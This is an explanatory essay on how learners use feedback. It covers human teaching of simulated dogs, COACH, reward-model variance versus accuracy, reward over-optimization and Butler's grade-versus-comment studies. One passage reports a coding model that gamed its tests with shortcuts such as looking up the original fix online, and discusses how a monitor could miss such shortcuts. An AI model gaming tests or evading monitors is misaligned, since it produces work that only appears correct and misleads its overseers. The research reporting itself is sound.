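In the first experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 39 people each judged 24 isolated steps by 24 different dogs. Their responses to the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average. The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, and 35 of the 39 thought it would. Combining these answers with the responses, the researchers found that 36 people had created at least one loop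 that, by their own answers, the dog would want to exploit.

About 15 people marked steps as correct or incorrect, but another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Rewarding the dog this way makes the problem worse, because it can collect those rewards by pacing back and forth.

People might stop rewarding the small steps once a dog had learnt them. To check, the researchers had 37 people train one dog that was programmed to improve no matter what they did. Rewards fell as the dog improved, but walking the loop on the last day still earned it +0.67 on average. In a version with seven days of perfect behaviour, the average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. So people do phase out rewards as a learner improves, but slowly.

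The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, with 180 people in each, in which the learner really did respond to the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximized reward. The other two treated each response as evidence about the behaviour that the teacher wanted:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a candidate for the target behaviour, $h$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback for taking action $a_i$ on tile $s_i$. One version started with all 2,592 possible policies on the grid equally likely. If the teacher praises a step up from the first tile, policies that include that step become more probable. Praising the step again only raises the probability of those same policies, so the learner gains nothing by walking in circles.

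People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path. But they were much more successful at getting the evidence-based learners into the house, while the reward-maximizers tended to stay outside and collect praise. This happened with both virtual dogs and a virtual four-year-old. Participants believed that a bonus depended on the learner's final performance, yet they reduced rewards for small steps no more when the learner was exploiting those rewards than when it wasn't.

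All six algorithms eventually learned from simulated teachers that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished walking backwards or entering the garden, so the task itself wasn't too hard for the reward-maximizers. With human teachers, the algorithms that were better at maximizing reward were generally harder to train. The designer gave the algorithms an update rule that treats rewards as incentives, but the teachers used rewards to send messages. The algorithms have no representation of the teacher and no built-in preference for a high score for its own sake.

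The grid was tiny, the learners had no goals of their own, and the participants were online workers who knew the dogs weren't real. The experiments also don't show how real dogs and children interpret praise. However, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people look for the message behind a punishment. Their participants expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one.

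### Changing the interpretation

If people send messages, a designer can keep the single channel and change how the algorithm interprets it. Cederborg and colleagues tested one such method, policy shaping, in Pac-Man. The learner treats each comment as evidence that an action was right or wrong, and assumes that the teacher is correct 70% of the time. One positive comment raises the probability that the action is good from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to about 84%. More praise can only bring it closer to 100%. The learner combines these probabilities with what it learns from the game's own score.

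Twenty-six people commented on recorded games. On one board, learners that used their comments averaged 462 points over 1,000 games of training, compared with 426 for learners with no teacher and 444 for learners with a simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy. On a harder board, the three averages were 413, 354 and 372. The simulated teacher criticized every departure from its own strategy, while people accepted other ways to win.

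In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that whether people praise an action depends on how the learner usually behaves. Policy shaping assumes that it doesn't. They told participants that a virtual dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing some forbidden tiles, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On average, participants praised its first step only when it was an improvement. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

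The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as a comment on the learner's current policy. It assumes that a person's response approximates the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward if it follows that policy from state $s$ onwards. The difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learnt to take the best, the middle one's advantage is −1 and the best one's is zero. This matches how teachers praise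 progress and then gradually stop.

The match with the dog experiment is only partial. A dog that performs alright and repeats its usual route should get feedback near zero, but people gave it the lowest average feedback of all. They had been told to teach the dog to reach the goal as fast as possible, and may have judged it partly by that standard.

COACH uses the same policy-gradient update that trains language models, with the person's number in place of $\Psi$. In the flour example, 0.5 makes picking up the flour more likely, and −0.2 makes putting it back less likely. The agent never adds up the praise it could collect in future, so it learns to bake the cake from the same numbers that trapped a reward-maximizer. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage, which a human teacher can only estimate by watching what the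 agent does.

They also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learnt five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, learnt the three simpler ones but failed at the two that built on earlier training. TAMER treats each response as a sample of how much reward an action deserves. In one test, a trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball and later gave a single reward for the same behaviour. The smaller reward lowered TAMER's estimate, and the robot drove away. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to support, so this trial doesn't show how well it would work for someone unfamiliar with it.

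COACH also handles hints and encouragement the same way it handles verdicts. If a player rewards the empty bowl just after Sophie puts down the spoon, COACH will make putting down the spoon more likely, just as Q-learning did. Reinterpreting the reward helps only with the kind of message the designer had in mind, whereas a separate button can keep hints or encouragement out of the reward channel, as long as people use it.

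## A reward model as teacher and as judge

Training a language model can take scores for more than a hundred thousand outputs, so developers often leave the scoring to a reward model. They usually choose one by its *accuracy*, the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. They are therefore choosing a teacher by how well it judges. Experiments since 2022 have found that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, and that a reward model's scores can stop tracking quality after a policy has trained on them.

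### Accuracy and variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model also needs enough *reward variance*, which is the variance of its scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy $\pi$ for the same prompt. The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between their scores. Variance therefore depends on the size of the gaps, whereas accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Variance also depends on the policy, because outputs that the policy almost never produces have little effect on the average. The batch of essays that all got 62 had a variance of zero, however well the examiner ranked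 essays in general.

Low variance slows learning, and Razin and colleagues prove a minimum for the delay. If a policy trains by policy gradient, the time $t$ that it needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\geq\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The policy before training is $\pi_0$, and the outer average is over the training prompts $x$. The constant $c$ depends on factors such as the length of the outputs and the size of the increase, but not on the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum time grows tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the score used in training. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly during training, so the researchers also show that the higher derivatives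 shrink, which rules this out.

According to a second theorem, a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly. This happens when it gives almost the same score to every output that the policy is likely to write, with tiny differences in the right order. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair of outputs wrongly can still teach quickly if it scores one good output far above everything else and the policy already writes that output fairly often. The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each output. A language model's outputs share the same weights, so the theorem applies to language models only loosely.

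### A small example

Suppose a policy can write only three outputs:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score from accurate model | Score from flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The accurate model ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its rewards is only about 0.01. Nearly all of that comes from C, which the policy writes once in a hundred attempts. The flawed model wrongly ranks B above C, but the variance of its rewards is about 0.25.

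If the policy is a table of the kind in the theorem, training on the flawed model's scores at first moves probability to B about 100 times as fast as training on the accurate model's scores, and raises the average true value of the outputs about 86 times as fast. At the start, it is also 1.7 times as fast as training on the true values, because the flawed scores exaggerate the gap between A and B. The minimum times in the bound differ only by a factor of three for the two models, so the actual delay can be far longer than the minimum the bound guarantees.

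The advantage of the flawed scores is temporary. A policy that trains on them ends up writing B nearly every time, which gives a true value of 0.6. With the accurate scores or the true values, it would eventually write C, which gives a true value of 1. Which reward model is the better teacher therefore depends on how long training lasts, as it did for the simulated agent that had to choose between worms and fish.

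Some training methods would shrink the difference. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which many developers use, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and divides the scores by their standard deviation. About 92% of groups of eight would contain no C, and in those groups a gap of 0.01 between A and B would count as much as a gap of 1. This helps only when the small gaps are correct, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation also magnifies the errors that real reward models make.

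### Accurate judges that teach badly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory in a setup where they could measure true quality exactly. They used a published reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences and trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training examples came from the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. They then trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using each of the six and ArmoRM itself as the source of reward, with all scores normalized to the same scale.

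The five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly, but their variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.26 for ArmoRM and 0.11 for the squeezed version. Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

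After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation means little because it comes from seven rewards, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow. A simple average of variance and accuracy correlated with the gain more strongly than either, at 0.94.

Another experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train several policies of up to about 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. When variance is high, a policy learns faster to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model overrates.

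A short calculation shows how the two properties combine. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, assume that each training step changes an output's probability in proportion to its advantage, meaning how far its score lies above the policy's average for that prompt. The true reward then changes by roughly

$$\Delta J \;\approx\; \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,A(y)\big] \;=\; \eta\,\rho\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_A$$

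where $\eta$ is the step size, $R$ is the true reward, $A$ is the advantage under the reward model, $\rho$ is the correlation between them, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_A$ are their standard deviations. A reward model needs both agreement with the truth, $\rho$, and spread, $\sigma_A$. If either is near zero, the policy barely improves. The formula is only a guide, because Ye and Benton found that the true reward sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive.

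A comparison from Tsinghua University and WeChat shows how far judging and teaching can come apart. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports how well several reward models judged pairs of answers, and how well an 8-billion-parameter model did after training on each one's scores:

| Source of scores | Judging, JudgeBench | Judging, RM-Bench | Trained policy, AlpacaEval 2 | Trained policy, WildBench |
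|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 52.1 | 67.7 | 50.6 | 22.3 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 66.0 | 85.2 | 35.2 | 17.5 |
| Trained rubric writer, 8 billion | 57.4 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 30.7 |

Nemotron was the best judge on both benchmarks, but the policy trained on its scores did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than before training. The rubric writer reads a set of the policy's current answers and writes weighted yes-or-no questions about their differences. A separate model answers the questions, and the weighted results add up to a score. The rubric writer's developers reward it for questions that separate the policy's answers and for agreement with a set of ranked examples. The agreement reward is needed because swapping every yes and no would separate the policy's answers just as well but reverse their ranking.

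The systems in this table differ in many ways, so the table can't show that variance caused the differences in teaching. It does show that Nemotron wasn't a better teacher than Skywork, despite leading it by 14 to 18 points as a judge. Standard tests are also poorly suited to catching this problem. Gehrmann points out that reward-model benchmarks often report only how often a model picks the best output, not whether its scores are well calibrated.

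### Choosing an evaluator for its job

Developers can use an evaluator in training without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, they keep the outputs that score above a threshold and train a model to imitate them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that rejection sampling calls for a different kind of evaluator than reinforcement learning does.

An evaluator used for filtering mainly has to keep out bad outputs. It can reject some good ones as long as enough remain, and its ranking of the outputs above the threshold doesn't matter. In reinforcement learning, every score affects the update, so the evaluator has to rank outputs consistently and give them clearly different scores. Uniformly low scores may be fair, but they leave almost no differences for the model to learn from.

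The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, compared four language models as evaluators of large coding projects. Each model graded up to four attempts at each of 104 projects, and the researchers checked the grades against the projects' own tests. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best attempt 67% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 55%. But the attempts that DeepSeek graded 8 or higher had a slightly better average test score than those Qwen graded that high (0.611 against 0.595). That gap is tiny for samples of 118 and 129 attempts, so the safest reading is that Qwen was better at ranking attempts but no better at filtering them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at both ranking and filtering.

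They also tested filtering in training. A model trained to imitate 9,139 filtered attempts scored 23.5 on a coding benchmark, compared with 21.6 for one trained on a random sample of the same size. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 attempts, good and bad, scored 24.8, so filtering was most useful when data or computing time was limited. The researchers didn't use the four evaluators' scores to train policies by reinforcement learning, so their advice for that case is based on the argument about gaps, which Razin and colleagues' results support.

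### What happens to the score once a policy trains on it

A reward model that guides training well at first can later stop measuring quality accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the usual way to study this. Having people rate a policy throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both models.

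The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, which is over-optimization in its plainest form.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from where it began:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

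They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the weights alone and simply takes $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed a simple curve in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimization raises the gold score, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the outputs are no better than the original policy's. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

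Larger proxies and more training labels led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

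Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Outputs that score ten points above average on the proxy will then have a true quality five points above average, on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but selecting for higher proxy scores still improves the outputs. A fall in true quality requires another kind of error, such as a bias towards length that does more damage as outputs grow longer.

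Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the possible gain over the original policy is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and $p$ is the fraction of possible outputs that suit a given prompt. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much however good the data is. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, so they can't point the policy to anything better than the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

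If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%, so collecting more data justifies letting the policy move only slightly further. The theory treats the quality of each output as independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones. Even so, the formula fitted experiments well, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

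### Judges that write out their reasoning

Many newer reward models are language models that state a verdict in words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on creative writing. Their gold evaluator, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story got more votes. On new pairs it matched the votes 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. "Answer-Only" judges gave just a verdict, while "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first.

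During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the update made the policy more likely to write stories like it. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages and policies, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess.

Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size, but Answer-Only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gap averaged 126 Elo points, and in five of the eight the 95% interval lay above zero. One Thinking judge was also a better teacher at 79.2% accuracy than later in its training, at 82.3%. The Thinking judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the Answer-Only judges by imitating correct verdicts, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse teacher.

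The policies also over-optimized. One trained on a Thinking judge's verdicts peaked at a rating of 803 and finished at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. From peak to finish, ratings fell by an average of 130 points with Thinking judges and 60 with Answer-Only judges. Part of this drop is an artefact of taking the highest of about 47 noisy ratings as the peak.

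With a Thinking judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130, and a policy half its size peaked around step 320. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy over-optimized no sooner than a smaller one, but they measured how far the policy had moved rather than the number of training steps. The larger policy here may have moved further with each step.

The gold evaluator also missed some flaws. At the highest-rated point of one Answer-Only run, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The evaluator could not detect this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time.

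### When the tests are the teacher

Over-optimization also occurs when a program does the grading. *The Verification Horizon* describes a coding model that was rewarded when its changes passed a project's tests. Some of its successes came from shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The researchers trained another version with a monitor that lowered the reward when it detected such behaviour.

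On average across three benchmarks, the model without the monitor passed the tests on 69% of tasks and the monitored model on 61%. When the researchers also counted solutions that set off the monitor as failures, the unmonitored model fell to 40% and the monitored one stayed at almost 61%, so choosing by the tests alone would have meant keeping the worse model.

But the monitor has a similar weakness. It both shaped the reward and decided which solutions counted as clean, so a model that had learned to take shortcuts the monitor missed would also have looked better. The researchers partly guarded against this by regularly having an AI reviewer search recent attempts during training for new kinds of shortcut, which they then added to the monitor.

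### Bringing back the expert

If a proxy becomes outdated as the policy changes, developers can update it. Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert with limited time. It wrote detailed feedback on each output and then scored it. The proxy was the same kind of model as the policy.

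The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings and raised the expert's rating by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain they could recover with far fewer gradings. One version of their method worked like this:

1. The expert grades fresh outputs from the current policy.
2. A language model turns the feedback into grading instructions for the proxy, and the researchers keep the instructions that bring its scores closest to the expert's.
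3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new outputs. If its rating hasn't clearly dropped, training continues. If it has, the proxy gets new instructions based on fresh feedback.

In another version, the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's written gradings, which changed its weights and not just its instructions. They updated it every few hundred steps without waiting for over-optimization.

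| Method | Short stories: gain recovered | Experiment plans: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewer gradings | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

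Updating the proxy's instructions helped little after the first round, and for experiment plans it did no better than keeping the original proxy. Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better, perhaps partly because the proxy stayed reliable for longer during training. However, a proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was still over-optimized within 200 steps of every update.

The experiments on rubrics also support updating the evaluator during training. After one round of training, the developers continued to train the policy with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the policy's latest answers. Training with the updated version led to larger gains on all four writing benchmarks.

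Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model. A score of 100% means only that a policy did as well as the one trained directly on the expert's scores. The researchers had to stop that training early because the outputs were becoming increasingly alike, which suggests that a policy can over-optimize against the expert too.

### Keeping one judge out of it

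A held-out evaluator can reveal over-optimization that the training score doesn't show, but it becomes less independent once developers use it to choose between versions of a policy.

Using an evaluator's ratings to choose among saved versions of a model puts much less pressure on the evaluator than training on its scores would. Choosing one of 47 versions passes on less than six bits of information from the evaluator, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score for every output. But the top-rated version's rating still tends to be too high. If all 47 versions were equally good and the errors in their ratings were independent, the top-rated one would look better than it was by about 2.2 standard errors on average. Versions from the same run resemble one another, so the real figure would be smaller.

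In a follow-up check, Raychev and colleagues took stories from the versions that the gold evaluator had rated highest and asked another model, Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the two kinds of training. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings implied that the Answer-Only policy should win about 68% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in another. It won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. The combined result, 42 of 80, is consistent with no difference between the two. The sample is too small to tell whether the gold evaluator had overrated the Answer-Only policies or Qwen3-235B judged the stories by different criteria.

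Ye and Benton involve their evaluator more deeply in training. In the version with updated instructions, the expert's checks determine whether training continues, and the researchers then add the same grades to the pool they use to correct the proxy. This makes good use of scarce feedback, but it means the policy has been learning the preferences of the same expert that measures the final result.

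Developers who want an independent measurement need one judge for training, another for choosing between versions, and a third used only at the end. The judges also need to make different mistakes. In the story-writing experiments, the gold evaluator, the smaller judges, the policies and the model that did the follow-up check were all from the Qwen3 family, so a fault common to that family could have gone undetected.

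## Schoolchildren who get a grade beside a comment

Unlike a language model that trains only on scores, a child who gets an essay back with a grade and a comment can read the grade and ignore the comment. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, reported the experiment that writers on teaching usually cite as evidence that a grade cancels the benefit of a comment. Some pupils received comments, some received grades, and some received both.

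### Two puzzles and three kinds of feedback

The pupils were fifth and sixth graders in 12 classes at four Israeli city schools. Butler randomly assigned four whole classes to each kind of feedback. Every child took part, but the analysis covers only 132, drawn at random from those whose school marks put them in the top or bottom quarter of their class. For each kind of feedback, it includes 22 high achievers and 22 low achievers.

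In each session the children spent ten minutes making words out of given letters and ten minutes coming up with ideas, such as different uses for an object. Long words and original ideas earned extra points. There were three sessions:

1. The children did the tasks without expecting any feedback.
2. Two days later they got that work back with feedback, then did similar tasks and expected the same kind of feedback again.
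3. Three hours after that, they got the second set back with feedback and did a final set. The experimenters told them that nobody would evaluate this one.

Each comment was one sentence saying that the child had thought of quite a few words or ideas and suggesting one improvement, such as writing more long words. Each grade was a number from 40 to 99, and the experimenters told the children it showed how they had done compared with their classmates.

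These are the average scores in each session:

| Feedback | Pupils | Words, 1st | Words, 2nd | Words, 3rd | Ideas, 1st | Ideas, 2nd | Ideas, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | High achievers | 18.8 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 19.4 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| Comment | Low achievers | 10.1 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Grade | High achievers | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Grade | Low achievers | 9.9 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
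| Both | High achievers | 19.6 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 18.7 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Both | Low achievers | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

The second session used somewhat different puzzles, so its scores are useful for comparing groups but not for tracking progress. Between the first session and the third, pupils given only comments improved by 29% to 39%, while those given grades, with or without a comment, declined by 9% to 40%.

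High achievers who expected another grade kept up on the word task in the second session, but they wrote more short words and fewer long ones than pupils who got comments. In the third session, with no more grades to come, their word scores fell too.

On the word task, pupils who got both kinds of feedback also did significantly worse than pupils who got only a grade. By the third session they were about 30% behind. Merely ignoring the comment wouldn't explain this, because they should then have done about as well as the pupils with only a grade. Perhaps a comment does some harm when it comes with a grade, or perhaps the classes differed in some way unrelated to feedback. Butler assigned whole classes but analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. With four classes to a group, a couple of restless classes could have affected the result.

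### What became of the suggestions

Butler also checked whether pupils improved at the particular thing their first comment had suggested. Among those who got only a comment and whose comment suggested more long words, 95% wrote more long words in the third session than in the first, and 42% wrote more short ones. Among those who got a grade as well, the figures were 35% and 24%. (These come from Butler's table. The text of the article has 92% in place of 95%.)

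The ideas task gave a similar result. When the comment suggested more unusual ideas, 77% of the pupils who got only a comment had more original ideas in the third session, compared with 20% of those who also got a grade.

Averaged over the table's five suggestions, 90% of pupils who got only a comment improved at what it suggested. Among pupils who also got a grade, 28% did, and 22% improved at things their comment hadn't mentioned, so the content of the comment made almost no difference to them. Each of these percentages describes a small group, since Butler had to split 44 pupils up according to the suggestion they had received.

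Chance may explain part of this pattern, but probably not the difference between the two groups. The comments usually suggested improving whatever the child had done worst, which is where a child has the most room to improve by chance. That was equally true for the pupils who also got a grade, yet they showed almost no such pattern. A general loss of effort is harder to rule out, because pupils who have stopped trying won't improve at much, whether or not they read the comment.

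A memory test gives some idea of whether the pupils took in the comments. After the third session, Butler asked them to write down the feedback they had received on the second session's ideas task. Of those given only a comment, 84% remembered all of it and 95% remembered at least part. Of those given a grade and a comment, 87% remembered the grade, but only 28% remembered the whole comment and 45% at least part.

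More than half of the children who got a grade beside a comment couldn't recall any of the comment, though it was only one sentence long and they had seen it earlier in the same session. They had more to remember, although the questionnaire asked for both the grade and the comment. They may also have skimmed the comment because the grade had already put them off the task.

### The 30% story

*The Butler Study (The Evidence)*, from Daniel Paul's School, gives a popular version of the experiment in which teachers gave all the pupils the same lessons. It reports that pupils who received comments improved by 30%, while those who received grades, or grades with comments, did not improve. The 30% is about right, but scores in the other two groups fell, and the experiment had no lessons. It measured performance on puzzles, which depends on effort as well as on anything the children had learnt.

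The grades also may not account for the whole fall. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much the children's scores would have fallen anyway as the puzzles lost their novelty. An earlier experiment with such a group, Butler and Nisan's *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (1986), gave 261 sixth graders similar tasks over three sessions. Some got comments, some got grades and some got nothing, but no group got both comments and grades.

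| Feedback | Words, 1st session | Words, 3rd session | Ideas, 1st session | Ideas, 3rd session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 38.7 | 55.5 | 24.9 | 32.6 |
| Grade | 39.8 | 52.6 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| None | 40.0 | 29.5 | 24.2 | 15.1 |

Pupils who got no feedback did badly on both tasks. With grades, scores on the word task stayed up almost as well as with comments, but scores on the ideas task fell nearly as far as with no feedback. So at least some of the decline among graded pupils in the later experiment could have happened without grades.

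The two experiments also had different results on the word tasks. Among pupils given grades, scores rose by 32% in the earlier experiment and fell by 13% to 16% in the later one, even though neither group expected feedback on the last set of tasks. The experiments differed in scoring, time limits and choice of pupils, but none of these obviously explains the reversal. In both experiments, comments were much better than grades for coming up with ideas.

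### Changing the aim or taking the attention

Butler explains the results by what the pupils were trying to do. *Task-involved* pupils want to get better at the task, and they judge their progress by what the task demands or by their own earlier work. *Ego-involved* pupils want to show high ability or hide low ability, so they compare themselves with others. On this account, comments should encourage task-involvement, and grades should encourage ego-involvement even when they come with a comment.

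On this account, a suggestion about long words is useful to a task-involved child, but an ego-involved child already knows from the grade how they compare with their classmates and may have little interest in the suggestion. This would also explain why high achievers kept working on the word task while they expected another grade. Once there were no more grades, the puzzles gave them no chance to show that they were better than their classmates. Their interest in the tasks also fell, from 6.4 out of 7 in the first session to 5.6 and then 4.5.

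A simpler explanation is that attention is limited and a number is quicker to take in than a sentence. If the grade is just a distraction, a teacher can avoid the problem by returning the comments a few days before the grade. But if the grade changes what the pupil is aiming for, expecting one could be enough to harm learning, whenever it arrives.

### Would a fixed standard be different?

Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, objects that the grades in Butler's experiment measured a child's rank in class rather than what the child had learnt. A grade based on clear criteria might have had quite different effects, and so might a comment telling the child that the paper was one of the poorest in the class.

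This is a fair objection, and there are other reasons not to generalize too far. The comments followed a formula and only repeated criteria that the experimenters had already read out to everyone. The tasks were short puzzles that the children enjoyed, and Butler and Nisan point out that much schoolwork isn't interesting. They also note that every child could succeed to some extent on the puzzles, which isn't true of every school task.

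But Guskey also claims that the grades affected only low achievers. That roughly fits the word task and the interest ratings in the second session, but not the results of the third, when high achievers who had received grades scored 32% lower on words and 40% lower on ideas than those who had received comments.

Pupils might also become ego-involved when they are graded against a fixed standard. Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera (2011), in *Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals*, studied students at Swiss professional schools, where teachers mark work out of 6 and 4 is a pass, so a mark need not depend on how classmates do. In their first experiment, 115 students were about to do an English listening exercise. Those who expected a grade for it cared more about not doing badly than those who didn't (5.3 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale), but no more about beating others (3.0 against 3.1).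 In two further experiments, expecting a grade made students care more about not doing badly even when they also expected a helpful comment.

So a grade can change students' aims without an explicit ranking, although here it only increased the wish to avoid failure. The researchers also note that students commonly compare grades in classes that use fixed criteria. However, they measured what students wanted just before a task, not what students did with a comment afterwards.

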